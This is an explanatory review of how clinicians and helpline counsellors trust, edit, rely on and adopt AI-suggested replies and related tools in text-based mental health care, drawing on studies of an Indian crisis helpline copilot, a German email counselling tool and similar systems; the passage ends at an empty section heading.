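# Clinician trust in AI-suggested replies in text-based mental health care

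## What is a suggested reply, and what does it mean to trust one?

A suggested reply is text that software offers a clinician as a possible answer to a client's message. The client receives it only if the clinician sends it. Some text-based mental health services now use this software, mostly in the hope of answering more people, faster, with their existing staff. "Clinician" here means a therapist, psychiatrist, nurse or professional counsellor. Many helplines also depend on volunteers and peer supporters, whose training varies, and findings about them may not apply to clinicians.

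### Services that work in writing

In messaging therapy, a client writes to the same therapist through an app over weeks or months, whenever something comes up. At Talkspace, an American provider, therapists read and answer messages at least once each working day, and some plans add live video sessions, according to *Gender Differences in Trajectories of Depressive Symptoms Among Talkspace Clients*. *Message-Based vs Video-Based Psychotherapy for Depression* (Pullmann, Rouvere and colleagues, 2025) compared this kind of therapy with weekly video sessions in a trial of 850 adults. Therapists answered messages between 15 minutes and 14 hours after contact. Of the clients assessed at week 5, 28.9% had responded to treatment by message and 27.7% by video, so messaging does not look less effective than video, at least for people like those in the trial, which excluded anyone with active suicidal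 thoughts.

Email counselling requires less commitment from the client. A person writes to a counselling service and gets a considered answer some time later, and the exchange may consist of a handful of emails. Online family counselling and addiction services in Germany work this way.

In a therapist-guided online course of cognitive behavioural therapy (a treatment that works on the links between thoughts, behaviour and mood), most of the teaching is in fixed modules. The client reads them and does the exercises, and the therapist writes feedback and answers questions. *Predictors of Disengagement and Symptom Improvement Among Adults With Depression* describes a Swedish trial that compared eight weeks of email therapy with a guided course of the same length. Nearly everyone finished (96% and 93%), and the two groups had similar outcomes six months later, though the email group had not done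 better than a waiting-list group.

Helpline chat is the most urgent of these settings. *Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling* (Pham, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) studies a free, 24-hour crisis helpline in India that works over WhatsApp. Its staff and volunteer counsellors often hold several conversations at once.

In helpline chat, both people are present and answer within seconds or minutes. The other services mostly use asynchronous messaging, in which each side answers when it can, often hours or days later. This difference limits how well findings from one apply to the other. A client in a live chat is watching the screen, so even the seconds a draft takes to load matter. One volunteer on the Indian helpline, speaking of high-risk cases, told Pham and colleagues, "I can write a better response than waiting for the copilot" (the drafting tool). An email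 counsellor would hardly notice the delay. But a clumsy sentence is harder to repair in email, because the reader may be alone with it until the following day, whereas a live chat counsellor can correct it in the next sentence. A therapist who has written to someone for months can also check a draft against everything she knows about that person, while a helpline counsellor may have known the client for only ten minutes.

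### One message, four kinds of help

Suppose a woman who looks after her mother writes to her therapist: "Mum was up four times last night. I shouted at her this morning and I can't stop crying."

The software might answer with a retrieved suggestion, a reply it picks from a bank of existing texts or from past conversations. Kearns, Bertram and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Skills Gap*, tested a platform at the University of Washington that ranked 78 prewritten replies by how well they fit the client's message. One starts with "I'm sorry to hear you haven't been sleeping well", and a system like this could plausibly rank it first. Because people wrote the reply in advance, it will not contain anything bizarre, but it also doesn't mention the shouting, which may be what hurts the client.

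A language model writes a generated draft anew for each message. It might read, "You sound worn out, and I can hear how guilty you feel about shouting at your mum. Many carers reach this point. What would help you rest tonight?" This is closer to what the client wrote, but nobody has vetted it. The model also added that she feels guilty, which may be true but which she never said.

With proposed edits, the therapist writes first. She types, "Sorry you had such a bad night. Have you asked your doctor about respite care?" and the software proposes adding "No wonder you're in tears" between the two sentences. HAILEY, a system for peer supporters, works similarly. Kearns and colleagues doubt that this approach saves a care provider time, since the provider has to write a message, read the feedback and then decide what to do with it.

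The last kind of help is advice on what to say next, which leaves the clinician to write the whole reply. The software might recommend that the therapist ask what happened just before the shouting and save practical tips for later. *CAIA in Practice* (Steigerwald, Bienlein and colleagues, 2026) tested a German tool that shows such advice in a panel beside the email thread.

Strictly speaking, only retrieved suggestions and generated drafts are suggested replies, because only they give the clinician a complete answer to send. Proposed edits and advice are similar, but they leave the clinician with more of the writing and probably more of the thinking, so evidence about them applies only indirectly to suggested replies.

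The therapist can send the generated draft as it stands, edit it, or ignore it and write her own reply. She might, for instance, cut the claim about guilt and the closing question, so that the client reads: "You sound worn out. Many carers reach this point. Tell me about this morning, if you'd like to." Real edits are often small and personal. On the Indian helpline, one counsellor added "I read your earlier msgs too" to an otherwise polished draft, which gave the client information the software did not have.

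Ignoring is the hardest of these to observe. The Indian tool drafts a reply only when a counsellor asks for one, so the records contain no rejected drafts from a counsellor who never asks.

### Trust, reliance and adoption

Research on trust in machines began well before language models, with autopilots and factory controls. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". For suggested replies, trust is the clinician's attitude that a suggestion will serve the client and the clinician's own aims when she cannot fully check this. She can never check it fully, because nobody knows for certain how a client will react to a message.

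Reliance is whether the clinician sends, edits or ignores the suggestion. Lee and See describe trust as an attitude that comes before reliance. People's beliefs about a machine (it is usually accurate, it misses sarcasm) shape their trust in it. Trust influences whether they intend to use the machine, and they act on that intention if circumstances allow. Trust therefore "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". Workload and people's confidence in their own ability also affect reliance, and the effort of using the machine may outweigh the benefit.

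A clinician can rely on a suggested reply without trusting it. For example, a helpline counsellor with three chats open may think the drafts are repetitive and often miss the point, but still skim and send one because a client has been waiting for four minutes. Pham and colleagues interviewed 20 counsellors, most of them volunteers, and found that 85% gave cognitive overload as a cue for using the tool. These counsellors may still have trusted the tool, but the finding shows that conditions during a shift affect what they do, as well as the quality of the draft.

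A clinician can also trust a suggested reply without relying on it. For example, a therapist who has written to the same man for five months might find a draft kind and accurate but close it because he is used to her short sentences and jokes, and she would rather sound like herself. One helpline volunteer said of the drafts, "They're still not my sentences," and nine in ten of the helpline interviewees raised similar worries about authenticity.

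Researchers therefore cannot use a questionnaire about trust to determine what people send, or a record of what people send to determine what they think of the tool.

### Relying too much and too little

Lee and See use "calibration" to mean how well a person's trust in a machine matches what the machine can do. Too much trust, or overtrust, leads people to use the machine where they should not. When they trust it too little, they don't use help that would benefit them. In one of Lee and See's examples, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In another, operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit.

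In written care, the corresponding errors are over-reliance, which is using a suggestion that the clinician should have changed or rejected, and under-reliance, which is rejecting or rewriting one that was good enough to use. Suppose the software writes decent sympathetic openings but is poor at noticing hints of suicide. A clinician who over-relies on it may send a breathing exercise to someone who has just written that their family would be better off without them, while one who under-relies on it may needlessly rewrite every opening line. On Lee and See's account, a clinician's trust should have functional specificity, meaning that it differs from one function of the software to another. Here, it should be high for the openings and low for anything that touches on risk.

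Poorly calibrated trust is only one cause of these errors. The counsellor who skims a draft at two in the morning over-relies on the tool if the draft is bad, even though she does not trust the tool at all. She already knows its weaknesses, so she needs fewer chats rather than a lecture about them. The therapist who prefers her own sentences under-relies, by definition, each time she discards a usable draft. She may still be right to do so if the client values her voice, so the term "under-reliance" should not imply criticism.

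Both errors are behaviours. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) treats over-reliance as a typically unintentional action, distinct from any feeling about the system. To count such actions, a researcher has to know which suggestions were bad. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, define over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. These definitions work when a task has a right answer, but there is no single right reply to a woman who shouted at her mother. Two good therapists would answer her differently, and each might edit the other's reply.

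Intensive care poses a similar difficulty, because doctors often cannot know at the time which treatment is best for a patient. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) watched 24 intensive care clinicians use software that recommended treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Some ignored it and some followed it, but others accepted part of a recommendation and adjusted or postponed the rest, which the researchers call negotiation. Editing a draft reply is much like this, and it makes reliance hard to score, because a clinician who keeps two sentences of a draft and drops the third may have relied on it exactly as much as she should.

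### Adoption

Adoption is continued use of the tool by a clinician or service over weeks and months. It differs from reliance on any one message. A clinician can open the tool every day for a year and discard most of its suggestions, or rely on it heavily for one difficult week and then stop using it.

Adoption is usually studied with the technology acceptance model, which goes back to Davis's *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology* (1989). In this model, two beliefs predict whether people will use a system: that it will improve their work (perceived usefulness) and that using it will take little effort (perceived ease of use). Davis found that ease of use correlated with current use at 0.45 in one study and with expected future use at 0.59 in another, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Usefulness correlated more strongly in both. Ease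 may matter mainly because a system that is easy to use seems more useful. Later researchers have added to the model. Pham and colleagues used a version that includes social influences, such as encouragement from managers. Pye, Hazell and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Threat as a Barrier to NHS Psychology Professionals' Adoption*, surveyed 201 British psychology professionals with a version that includes threats to their personal and professional identity. Such surveys often measure whether people intend to use a tool, as a proxy for whether they do. They also don't measure whether the tool helps clients, so a service could enthusiastically adopt one that clinicians find useful and easy to use but that slightly harms clients.

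### Measuring time and editing

Drafting time is how long a clinician spends composing one reply. Turnaround is the time from the client's message to the reply, including the wait before anyone opens the message. Suppose the woman writes at ten on Sunday evening, and her therapist opens the message at nine on Monday and spends six minutes writing and sending a reply. Drafting time is six minutes and turnaround is eleven hours and six minutes. A suggested reply that halves the drafting time saves the therapist three minutes, which adds up over a day of messages, but it shortens the client's wait by less than half of one per cent. In live chat, where the counsellor is already at the keyboard, drafting time can make up most of the turnaround, and the client would notice the same saving.

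Researchers often use the BLEU score, a measure from 0 to 1 of how much wording two texts share, to see how far clinicians change a draft. *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) describes it as a test for machine translation that compares the machine's version with a professional translator's. For runs of one, two, three and four words, the calculation finds the share in the tested text that also occur in the other. It then takes the geometric average of the four shares (the fourth root of their product) and lowers the result if the tested text is shorter than the one it is compared with.

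Suppose the draft is "It sounds exhausting and I am glad you told me", and the therapist sends "It sounds lonely and I am glad you told me". She has changed one word, so 9 of the 10 single words match, as do 7 of the 9 word pairs, 5 of the 8 triplets and 4 of the 7 runs of four. The product of those shares is 0.25, and its fourth root is about 0.71. Nothing is deducted for length because the sentences are equally long.

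The score drops to 0.71 for a single changed word because the sentence is short. The same swap in the middle of a forty-word draft would leave the score at about 0.93. Pham and colleagues treated any score above 0.9 as no substantial edit, after checking by hand that such pairs usually differed only in punctuation or minor wording. That rule is reasonable for large numbers of messages, but it can mislead about a particular one because BLEU compares wording, not meaning. Changing "tomorrow" to "tonight" in a safety plan could count as no substantial edit. A draft sent unchanged also scores 1 whether the clinician read it closely and agreed with it or never read it.

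## When do counsellors send, edit or ignore a suggestion in daily work?

The most detailed record of what people do with generated drafts in mental health care comes from the Indian helpline that Pham and colleagues studied, which the Vandrevala Foundation runs. On 8 March 2025, the foundation added the copilot to counsellors' chat screen. Counsellors can request a draft at any point in a conversation, and it appears in a separate panel. The software is set up to follow the helpline's training guidelines. Using it is optional, though the helpline's leaders encourage it through training. *Are you an AI?* (Shah, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) reports that counsellors may not use unsanctioned AI, such as outside chatbots, during live chats.

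Pham and colleagues interviewed 20 counsellors for 30 to 60 minutes each and watched eight others at work for about half an hour. They surveyed 56 people who had used the tool for at least a month. They collected 94,209 messages that 108 counsellors sent while using the tool in its first seven months and compared drafts with the messages that clients received.

Sixteen of the 20 interviewees and three of the eight people the researchers watched were volunteers, so the results do not describe clinicians alone. Many of the volunteers were well trained, though (82% of survey respondents had a postgraduate psychology degree).

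The interviewees also do not represent the whole helpline, because the researchers chose them to cover a wide range, from people who had never used the tool to a volunteer who had requested more than 10,000 drafts by March 2026. Uneven use could affect the message data too. The 108 counsellors sent an average of 872 messages each, but a few heavy users may have sent a large share of the total, and the paper does not break it down by person. Many of the message percentages could therefore reflect the habits of a few people.

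### Asking for a draft

Pham and colleagues do not report how many replies counsellors wrote without asking for a draft, so it is unclear how often they wanted help. They do report the counsellors' reasons, and the table shows the share of people who gave each one.

| Point raised | Interviews (20 people) | Shadowing (8 people) | Open survey answers (56 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for a draft when stuck | 90% | 75% | 20% |
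| Asks when overloaded | 85% | 50% | 14% |
| Asks for help with phrasing | 85% | 38% | 18% |
| Asks when short of time | 60% | 75% | 18% |
| Tool caught something the counsellor missed | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| Drafts sound robotic | 75% | 38% | 21% |
| Drafts are repetitive | 55% | 63% | 23% |
| Drafts offer solutions too early | 45% | 38% | 11% |
| Drafts miss context | 40% | 63% | 18% |

The survey figures are much lower because they count only what people wrote unprompted. Small differences in the other columns mean little, since one interviewee accounts for five percentage points and one shadowed counsellor for more than twelve. The researchers also counted a point if at least one of the three coders found it in the transcript. The coders initially agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.44, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), but kappa rose to 0.91 after they resolved their disagreements.

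A draft can help counsellors who are stuck or overloaded because it gives them something to react to. One interviewee said that the copilot "gives a moment to think" and moved some of the emotional load from the counsellor to the software. Counsellors described dealing with long accounts of trauma and several chats at once. Some also used the tool to understand clients who wrote in broken English, or to get an answer in English when a client wrote in Hindi.

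A period of overload may also be a bad time to rely on the tool. Counsellors reported that its content was less accurate when they were handling several cases at once, and they reported other technical problems such as blank drafts and slow loading. If that is right, drafts get worse in the same conditions that lead many counsellors to ask for them and leave the least time to check them.

Suggestions can also help counsellors by drawing attention to details they missed. One counsellor had not noticed the absence of a client's husband until the copilot picked it up, and then her "whole perspective changed". Another had overlooked a client's relationship with their mother. Such a draft can be useful even if nobody sends it, because the counsellor might use the detail but write a better reply herself. A log of messages would probably show this as a rejection.

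### How often did counsellors accept the drafts?

Pham and colleagues write that counsellors "frequently accepted copilot suggestions", but neither the paper nor its appendices gives an acceptance rate. The closest-looking figure, 70.5%, is easy to mistake for one.

To study edits, the researchers started with all 94,209 messages and excluded those where the counsellor had rejected the draft or made no substantial edit (a BLEU score above 0.9). This left 27,778 messages, so they excluded 66,431, or 70.5% of the total. The 70.5% figure therefore seems to cover both rejected and nearly unchanged drafts, although its placement straight after the second group could suggest that counsellors sent seven in ten drafts almost unchanged. That reading would be correct only if the 94,209 messages contained no rejections.

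The difference could be large. If counsellors rejected 20,000 drafts, they used 74,209 and sent 46,431 of those (63%) almost unchanged. If they rejected 40,000, the share falls to 49%. The published numbers fit either case and establish only that counsellors substantially edited 29.5% of the messages.

It is unclear from the interviews how often counsellors edit the drafts they use. The coders marked 65% of interviewees as always or usually editing, but also 50% as sometimes editing and 35% as rarely editing, so they must have put some people in more than one group. If most counsellors do edit most of the drafts they use, the messages would show the same pattern only if counsellors had rejected more than 38,000 drafts, about 41% of the total. If they rejected fewer, then many of their edits were too small to count, or the heaviest users edit least, or counsellors edit less than they think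 they do.

A Dutch trial published in 2025 does separate the three outcomes, though on a far smaller scale and with retrieved suggestions. In *Real-time assistance in suicide prevention helplines using a deep learning-based recommender system*, Salmi, Mérelle and colleagues gave 27 counsellors on a suicide prevention chat service access to a tool that searched past conversations for similar moments. It drew only on chats that clients had rated positively and showed five possible replies. The researchers disabled copy-and-paste so that counsellors would put suggestions into their own words.

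Researchers examined 180 occasions on which a counsellor opened the suggestion tool. Many were badly timed, for instance because the counsellor had already replied or the client was still writing. That left 64 well-timed requests, and in 53 of them the researchers judged that the five suggestions contained something usable. Counsellors copied a suggestion in 15 of the 53 cases (28%), used parts of one in 21 (40%) and wrote something different in 17 (32%). In the 11 cases with nothing usable, they used none of the suggestions.

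These counsellors used none of the unusable suggestions and ignored about a third of the usable ones. This pattern looks cautious, but it is weak evidence about their judgement because the same two researchers decided both whether a suggestion was usable and whether the counsellor had used it. Seeing a counsellor use a suggestion could easily make it look more usable. The 28% may also be higher with a tool that allows pasting, since these counsellors had to retype anything they copied.

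Salmi and colleagues think counsellors who opened the tool after replying may not have trusted it yet, or may have lacked practice. Some may also have been comparing its answer with their own, which would be a sensible way to decide whether to trust it.

### What counsellors changed

Pham and colleagues used a language model to compare each of the 27,778 substantially edited messages with its draft and label the changes. A message could have several labels. Counsellors removed a question in 55.0% of the edited messages and changed one in 25.7%. They removed statements of empathy in 33.5% and added them in 7.5%. They made the message more specific in 16.5%.

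The researchers checked a random subset of the labels by hand but give no error rate. The counts and percentages in their table imply about 27,020 messages, some 760 fewer than they report. With the larger total, the share with a question removed would be 53.5%, so the discrepancy makes little difference. More importantly, the percentages are shares of edited messages only. Counsellors removed a question in 14,856 messages, about 16% of all 94,209.

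Two examples from the researchers' instructions to the language model show the kinds of judgement involved. They are probably tidier than most real edits.

In the first example, the client felt blamed all the time and had nowhere safe to talk. The AI's draft contained sympathy, an offer to listen and a closing question, "What would you like to focus on or talk about next?" The counsellor kept the sympathy but cut the question, ending the reply with "I am here to support you and listen".

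A counsellor might remove the question, even though it isn't wrong and a supervisor might well approve of it, because it makes a distressed person choose a topic when they have just raised one. Without it, the client can carry on about being blamed, or take a minute before writing anything. The counsellor is judging the pace and who should lead the conversation. When the researchers watched counsellors at work, some removed or softened early questions to build rapport and let the client guide the chat. Other counsellors liked the questions, so the same draft may be ready to send for one counsellor and need an edit for another.

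The decision to cut a question from a suggested reply also depends on the setting. In live chat, a counsellor can still ask the question a minute later if the client goes quiet, but a counsellor working by email cannot.

This edit also shows that a BLEU score can make simple deletion look like heavy rewriting. The counsellor kept 32 of the draft's 48 words and added none, but the score is about 0.6. Every run of words in her message matches the draft, so the score is below 1 only because her message is shorter. Messages with a question removed had a mean score of 0.518, but much of the change may be deletion, which takes a few seconds.

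In the second example, the draft reply to a client with the made-up name Nila opens with how hard it must be "not to have that support system", followed by thanks for sharing and an invitation to share further thoughts and feelings. The counsellor replaced the opening with Nila's actual difficulty, which was that friends had been against another relationship "because of what happened before", making it hard to talk to them. She kept the thanks and the offer of support but dropped the invitation to say more.

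Here the counsellor is judging whether the reply fits this conversation. The draft's opening would suit thousands of people, but her own sentence shows Nila that somebody has read the messages. The counsellor wrote the part that needed knowledge of Nila and left the routine parts to the software. That seems a good way to divide the work, as long as she has time to do her part.

Counsellors removed empathy more than four times as often as they added it, but empathetic wording was the benefit they volunteered most often in the survey (28.6%). One interviewee said, "I tend to sometimes speed up... and forget the empathy part", and valued the copilot as a reminder. The most likely explanation is that the drafts contain more sympathy than many messages need. In another example, the draft acknowledges that the client is managing a lot alone, then asks whether they have talked to someone who could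 help them say that they want to leave their job. The counsellor sent only the question, which might be cold as a first reply but would be kind after three sympathetic messages in a row.

The paper does not report how many drafts contained sympathy or a question. If nearly all of them did, counsellors had many chances to remove these and little reason to add them. The percentages therefore cannot show that counsellors want less empathy in general than the software offers, since they may just want it in fewer messages. Some of the missing questions may also have reached the client in a later message, because the analysis compares each draft with a single message and people on WhatsApp often split what they say into several.

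### Why counsellors turned drafts down

In the open survey answers, respondents mentioned repetition most often as a limitation, followed by missing context. Of the 56 respondents, 29 named at least one limitation, while 17 answered "none" when asked about barriers.

Repetition probably bothers counsellors more than it bothers clients. A counsellor who requests 50 drafts in a week may tire of "I can only imagine", but a client who reads it once could find it comforting. If the counsellor deletes the phrase every time because she is tired of it, some of her edits are under-reliance on the suggestions. But she is right to cut it when it appears three times in the same chat, because the client will notice the repetition too.

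Software can pick up a fact that a tired reader overlooked and still misjudge what the client most needs to hear, so the complaint about context is compatible with the praise for catching missed details. Some counsellors must have said both, since 70% of interviewees raised one and 40% the other. The tool is hard to trust because a counsellor cannot tell whether a draft has caught a missed detail or misjudged the client's needs until she checks it against the conversation.

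Counsellors also objected that drafts offered solutions too early. One had seen the copilot jump to coping mechanisms "way too soon", and a survey respondent wrote that it "does not allow enough space for the client to open up". Sharma (2024), in *Human-AI Collaboration to Support Mental Health and Well-Being*, found a similar problem in language models of the time, which gave more problem-solving advice than is recommended when clients shared emotions. A counsellor can delete a suggested breathing exercise, but if the draft is built around it, there may be little left to send.

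Better software could plausibly reduce all of these faults, but even a perfect draft would be open to the objection that its sentences are "not my sentences". Many counsellors dealt with this by editing drafts to suit their personal style, which 85% of interviewees described doing. In 45% of interviews, counsellors wanted the tool to adapt to their style, which would save them some of that editing. It is less clear whether this would satisfy a counsellor who worries about authenticity, since she still wouldn't have written the draft, however well it imitated her.

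A few people's reasons for not using suggestions had little to do with any particular draft. One survey respondent objected to the environmental damage caused by generative AI, and one interviewee avoided the tool because they wanted to learn the work without it. Many interviewees said they used the tool less after clients asked whether they were talking to an AI.

### How much does "98% helpful" mean?

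In the survey, 55 of 56 respondents (98.2%) rated the copilot helpful or extremely helpful, and 89.3% said they were likely to continue using it. Most agreed that it improved their efficiency (80.4%), reduced their stress (78.6%) and helped them structure and frame sentences (83.9%).

The choice of respondents explains part of this enthusiasm. In April and May 2025, the researchers sent the survey to the 69 counsellors who had used the tool for a month. The helpline made the tool available to more than 200 counsellors over the course of its use, but those who had never tried it or had given up after a week were unlikely to be asked. People who keep using a voluntary tool generally find it helpful, so a high score was almost certain. The 13 who did not answer matter less, because even if all of them disliked the tool, 80% of the 69 would still have called it helpful.

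The scale also leaned positive, with three favourable answers out of five. The middle one was "somewhat helpful", so respondents with no strong view had no neutral option. This did not inflate the 98.2%, which counts only the top two answers. The tool was at most three months old, so the answers describe early impressions of software that the helpline continued to improve.

The results for efficiency and stress are also self-reports. Pham and colleagues did not time replies or compare the stress of counsellors with and without the tool. Counsellors may well feel faster because starting a reply is easier, even if reading and editing the draft takes as long as writing a reply from scratch. The relief may still be real, and valuable in such exhausting work. Of the 20 counsellors with less than six months' experience, 17 reported less stress, compared with four of the seven with more than three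 years. Seven people are too few to establish a difference, though it would make sense if those who find the work hardest benefited most.

Several authors declare commercial interests. Swaminathan, a joint first author, works for Benchmark Health and owns equity in it, Cerebral and Daybreak Health. Others have jobs or shares at Microsoft and Coherence Health, and the senior author, Nigam Shah, co-founded two health data companies. None of them declares a stake in the copilot. The helpline's involvement is probably more important. One of its staff is a co-author who helped conceive the study and gather the data, and its leaders helped recruit people for the survey and interviews. Counsellors who knew that their managers favoured the tool may have spoken more favourably about it than they would have to a stranger. The researchers acknowledge the weaknesses of the evidence and say that acceptance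 by counsellors is not enough to show that care improves.

Survey respondents were much less positive about whether moving from manual counselling to the copilot fitted their counselling approach, with 54% agreeing, 32% neutral and 14% disagreeing. So at least 25 people must have called the tool helpful without agreeing that it suited the way they counsel.

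## What makes clinicians trust a suggestion, and what destroys that trust?

Clinicians can usually say why they distrust a tool, but they may be mistaken about the cause. A counsellor who complains that a draft is inaccurate may mainly dislike the fact that software wrote it, and might have accepted the same mistake in a colleague's message. To separate such causes, researchers have to vary one while holding the others constant, which they have done for accuracy, the label "AI" and, less conclusively, explanations. The evidence on the other likely causes (fit with the clinician's way of working, control over the tool and experience with it) comes mostly from interviews and surveys of clinicians. None of the experiments used suggested replies, so their findings apply to suggested replies only by analogy.

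### Accuracy and the label "AI"

In an experiment published in 2023, researchers in Canada asked psychiatrists to read notes from four appointments with an invented patient, Jane Smith, who had depression and social anxiety. Each note came with a short summary and a treatment recommendation, and the researchers deliberately put errors in some of these. One summary left out the side effects of Jane's medication, and one recommendation was to lower the dose of a drug that was helping her. All the psychiatrists were given the same text, but the researchers told some of them, chosen at random, that AI had produced the summaries and recommendations, and told the rest that Jane's own psychiatrist had written them. Of the 83 psychiatrists who took part, most were still in training, and 74 finished.

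Psychiatrists gave correct recommendations an average score of 3.37 out of 5 and incorrect ones 1.80. Who they thought had written the recommendation had a smaller effect. Correct recommendations scored 3.61 among psychiatrists who thought a colleague had written them and 3.13 among those who thought AI had. Both groups gave incorrect recommendations similarly low scores.

Mistakes in the summaries led to a drop of only 0.65 points, probably because they were harder to spot. A psychiatrist can see at once that lowering a helpful dose is odd, but has to go back to the full note to see that a summary has left out the side effects. With suggested replies, too, accuracy can affect a therapist's trust only if she can see it. A stilted sentence is obvious, but she may have to reread the client's message to notice that a draft ignores a hint about suicide.

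Psychiatrists rated summaries lower when they were labeled as AI-written than when they were attributed to a colleague (3.07 against 3.48), whether the summaries were right or wrong. The gap was smaller for questions that required comparing the summary with the note, such as those about accuracy, and larger for questions about usefulness. The researchers suggest that psychiatrists relied on a general impression of AI when they were not looking closely. If so, a clinician who checks every draft would care less about its source than one who skims. This explanation is tentative because it rests on an exploratory analysis.

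The comparison also put the AI at a disadvantage. Jane's own psychiatrist would have known her, so participants may have rated the AI lower because it had no history with Jane rather than because it was an AI. A fairer test would have compared the AI with a colleague who had never met her. Most participants also knew little about AI, and attitudes may have changed since the study.

In *AI aversion?*, Brandtzaeg had 440 Norwegians aged 17 to 21 judge written mental health advice. Like clinicians, they were more critical when they knew that AI had generated it.

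Counsellors who use a drafting tool know that every draft comes from software. Knowing this might lower their trust in the tool as a whole, but it can't explain why a counsellor sends one draft and deletes the next.

### Wrong facts and debatable ideas

The email counselling trial by Steigerwald and colleagues is closer to daily practice. Their tool, CAIA, summarises the client's emails, offers hypotheses about what might be going on and gives advice on method in panels beside the email thread, but it does not write replies.

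The trial lasted four weeks and involved 34 professional counsellors. Fourteen worked in addiction counselling, nine worked in family and youth counselling, and 11 had recently qualified in online counselling. Their clients were 13 trained students who acted out realistic cases, each writing to two or three counsellors at once. Counsellors wrote 141 of the 321 messages in the resulting 36 email threads. CAIA updated its panels as the threads grew, generating 1,257 outputs. The researchers collected 58 comments and logged which panels 31 counsellors opened; the other three declined tracking.

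| Function | What it gives the counsellor | Share of panel openings | Positive comments | Negative comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on method | Ideas for the next step | 16.8% | 8 | 5 |
| Hypotheses | Possible patterns in the client's relationships | 15.8% | 3 | 7 |
| Counselling history | A summary of each message | 15.0% | 5 | 1 |
| Counselling brief | What the client wants from counselling | 13.1% | 5 | 4 |
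| Current situation | Facts about home, work and health | 12.7% | 3 | 2 |
| Network graph | A diagram of the people in the client's life | 11.7% | 1 | 14 |

Counsellors' own notes and highlights account for the remaining openings. A seventh AI function, which wrote subject lines, was always visible and drew no comments.

Of the 33 negative comments, 14 were about the network graph. Counsellors liked the idea of a quick overview, but the software gave people the wrong roles and showed the same institution twice. If it showed the woman from the earlier example as her mother's sister, her counsellor would have to check every other line in the diagram, which would take as long as drawing it herself.

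Counsellors opened the graph less as their threads went on, but they may have needed a diagram less once they knew who was in the family. Use of the counselling brief also fell in the later stages, even though it was much better received, so the drop in graph use is weak evidence of lost trust. The comments are better evidence that errors put people off, although the paper does not report how many counsellors wrote them, and a few annoyed people could account for many of the 14.

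Counsellors opened the advice on method more than any other function, accounting for 190 of the 1,128 openings. Some found its suggestions inappropriate or at odds with professional standards, but others valued the "fresh impulses" and said that they could "easily just start writing". Its mistakes probably did less damage than the graph's because a counsellor can skip a bad idea in a list and use the next one, whereas one wrong relationship makes the whole graph suspect.

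The gap in openings is smaller than the gap in comments, partly because a counsellor has to open a panel to find out that it is wrong. Counsellors also tended to go through the panels in the order they appeared on the screen. A better measure is which panels they had open while writing to clients. The hypotheses or the advice on method were open in 25.7% of typing sessions, compared with 17.6% for the four summary functions combined. This measure is still imperfect, since some counsellors may have left a panel open without looking at it.

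The hypotheses are the most puzzling case. Seven of the ten comments about them were negative, with counsellors calling them "superficial" or "not professionally grounded", yet counsellors opened them more than anything except the advice on method and kept them open for a long time. Steigerwald and colleagues think the hypotheses prompted reflection even in counsellors who disagreed with them. For example, the software might suggest that the woman who shouted at her mother is really angry with a brother who never helps. Her counsellor might disagree but, in working out why, realise that the client has never mentioned anyone else who could take a night shift. Counsellors also switched between the hypotheses and the facts about the client's situation more often than expected by chance, perhaps because they were testing one against the other.

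A hypothesis can be useful to a counsellor who does not trust it, because she only has to think about it. A suggested reply is less likely to be useful without that trust. It might still help her find her own words, but if she sends it, the client reads any flaws in it.

There are also more mundane explanations. The researchers had asked counsellors to explore the tool, and new hypotheses appeared after every client message, so counsellors always had something new to read. The critics may also not have been the heavy users, since there were 178 openings and only ten comments. The errors came from a fairly small language model (Mistral Small 3.1, from 2025), and a current model would probably make fewer.

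### Seeing where a statement came from

If clinicians can only respond to the errors they see, a tool that shows its sources should help them decide how far to trust it. *Exploring Customizable Interactive Tools for Therapeutic Homework Support in Mental Health Counseling* (Wang, Escamilla and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with TheraTrack, which summarises the diaries, mood ratings and exercises that clients complete between sessions. Therapists can trace a statement in the summary to the client's original entry, or ask a chatbot what the statement is based on.

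Fourteen therapists had a short tutorial, spent 15 to 20 minutes exploring an invented case and then gave an interview. Eight of them (57%) reported strong trust in the summaries, and the others reported moderate confidence. Sceptical therapists checked the summary against the client's data and came to trust it when the two matched. One said that being able to ask the software what information lay behind a connection "does really help build my trust". Others trusted the summary from the start because it looked credible, and felt reassured that they could check it if they needed to.

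This second kind of trust is more fragile than it sounds, because a link only helps a therapist who clicks on it. Wang and colleagues point out that a summary can link to real entries and still leave out the most important one. They conclude that therapists often trusted their own oversight more than the software. The case was also easy to oversee, with complete data and only one client. Everyone used the version with links, so it is unclear how much they would have trusted the summaries without links.

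The sepsis study by Sivaraman and colleagues compared three ways of presenting AI advice: as plain text, with a chart of the patient data behind it, and with a chart of alternative treatments. Each of the 24 clinicians saw one case with each version and one without advice. They rated the advice 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when they saw the patient data than when they saw only text. But their choices exactly matched the software's recommendation about 42% of the time with every version, compared with 33% without advice. With only 24 decisions per version, the study could have missed a modest effect of the explanations on how often clinicians followed the advice.

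The totals also combine very different habits. Seven clinicians ignored the advice in every case, 12 negotiated over parts of it, three either took a recommendation whole or rejected it, and two always followed at least part of it. The negotiators rated the advice most useful, at 4.6 out of 7 compared with 2.8 for everyone else. The study used cases chosen because the software disagreed with common practice, so it shows how clinicians handle surprising advice, not how often they would accept advice in everyday practice.

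Showing sources can also reduce trust, sometimes rightly. Some of CAIA's summaries had links to the client's own words, but counsellors still complained about information "with no basis in the message content". The links may have helped them notice the unsupported information.

Links from a suggested reply to the client's messages would help therapists catch invented facts. If a draft says "you were up four times last night", the software can link to the sentence where the client wrote this. But the decision to comfort the client before asking a question is a matter of judgement and has no such source, so therapists would still have to judge the tone and timing themselves.

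### Fit with the clinician's approach

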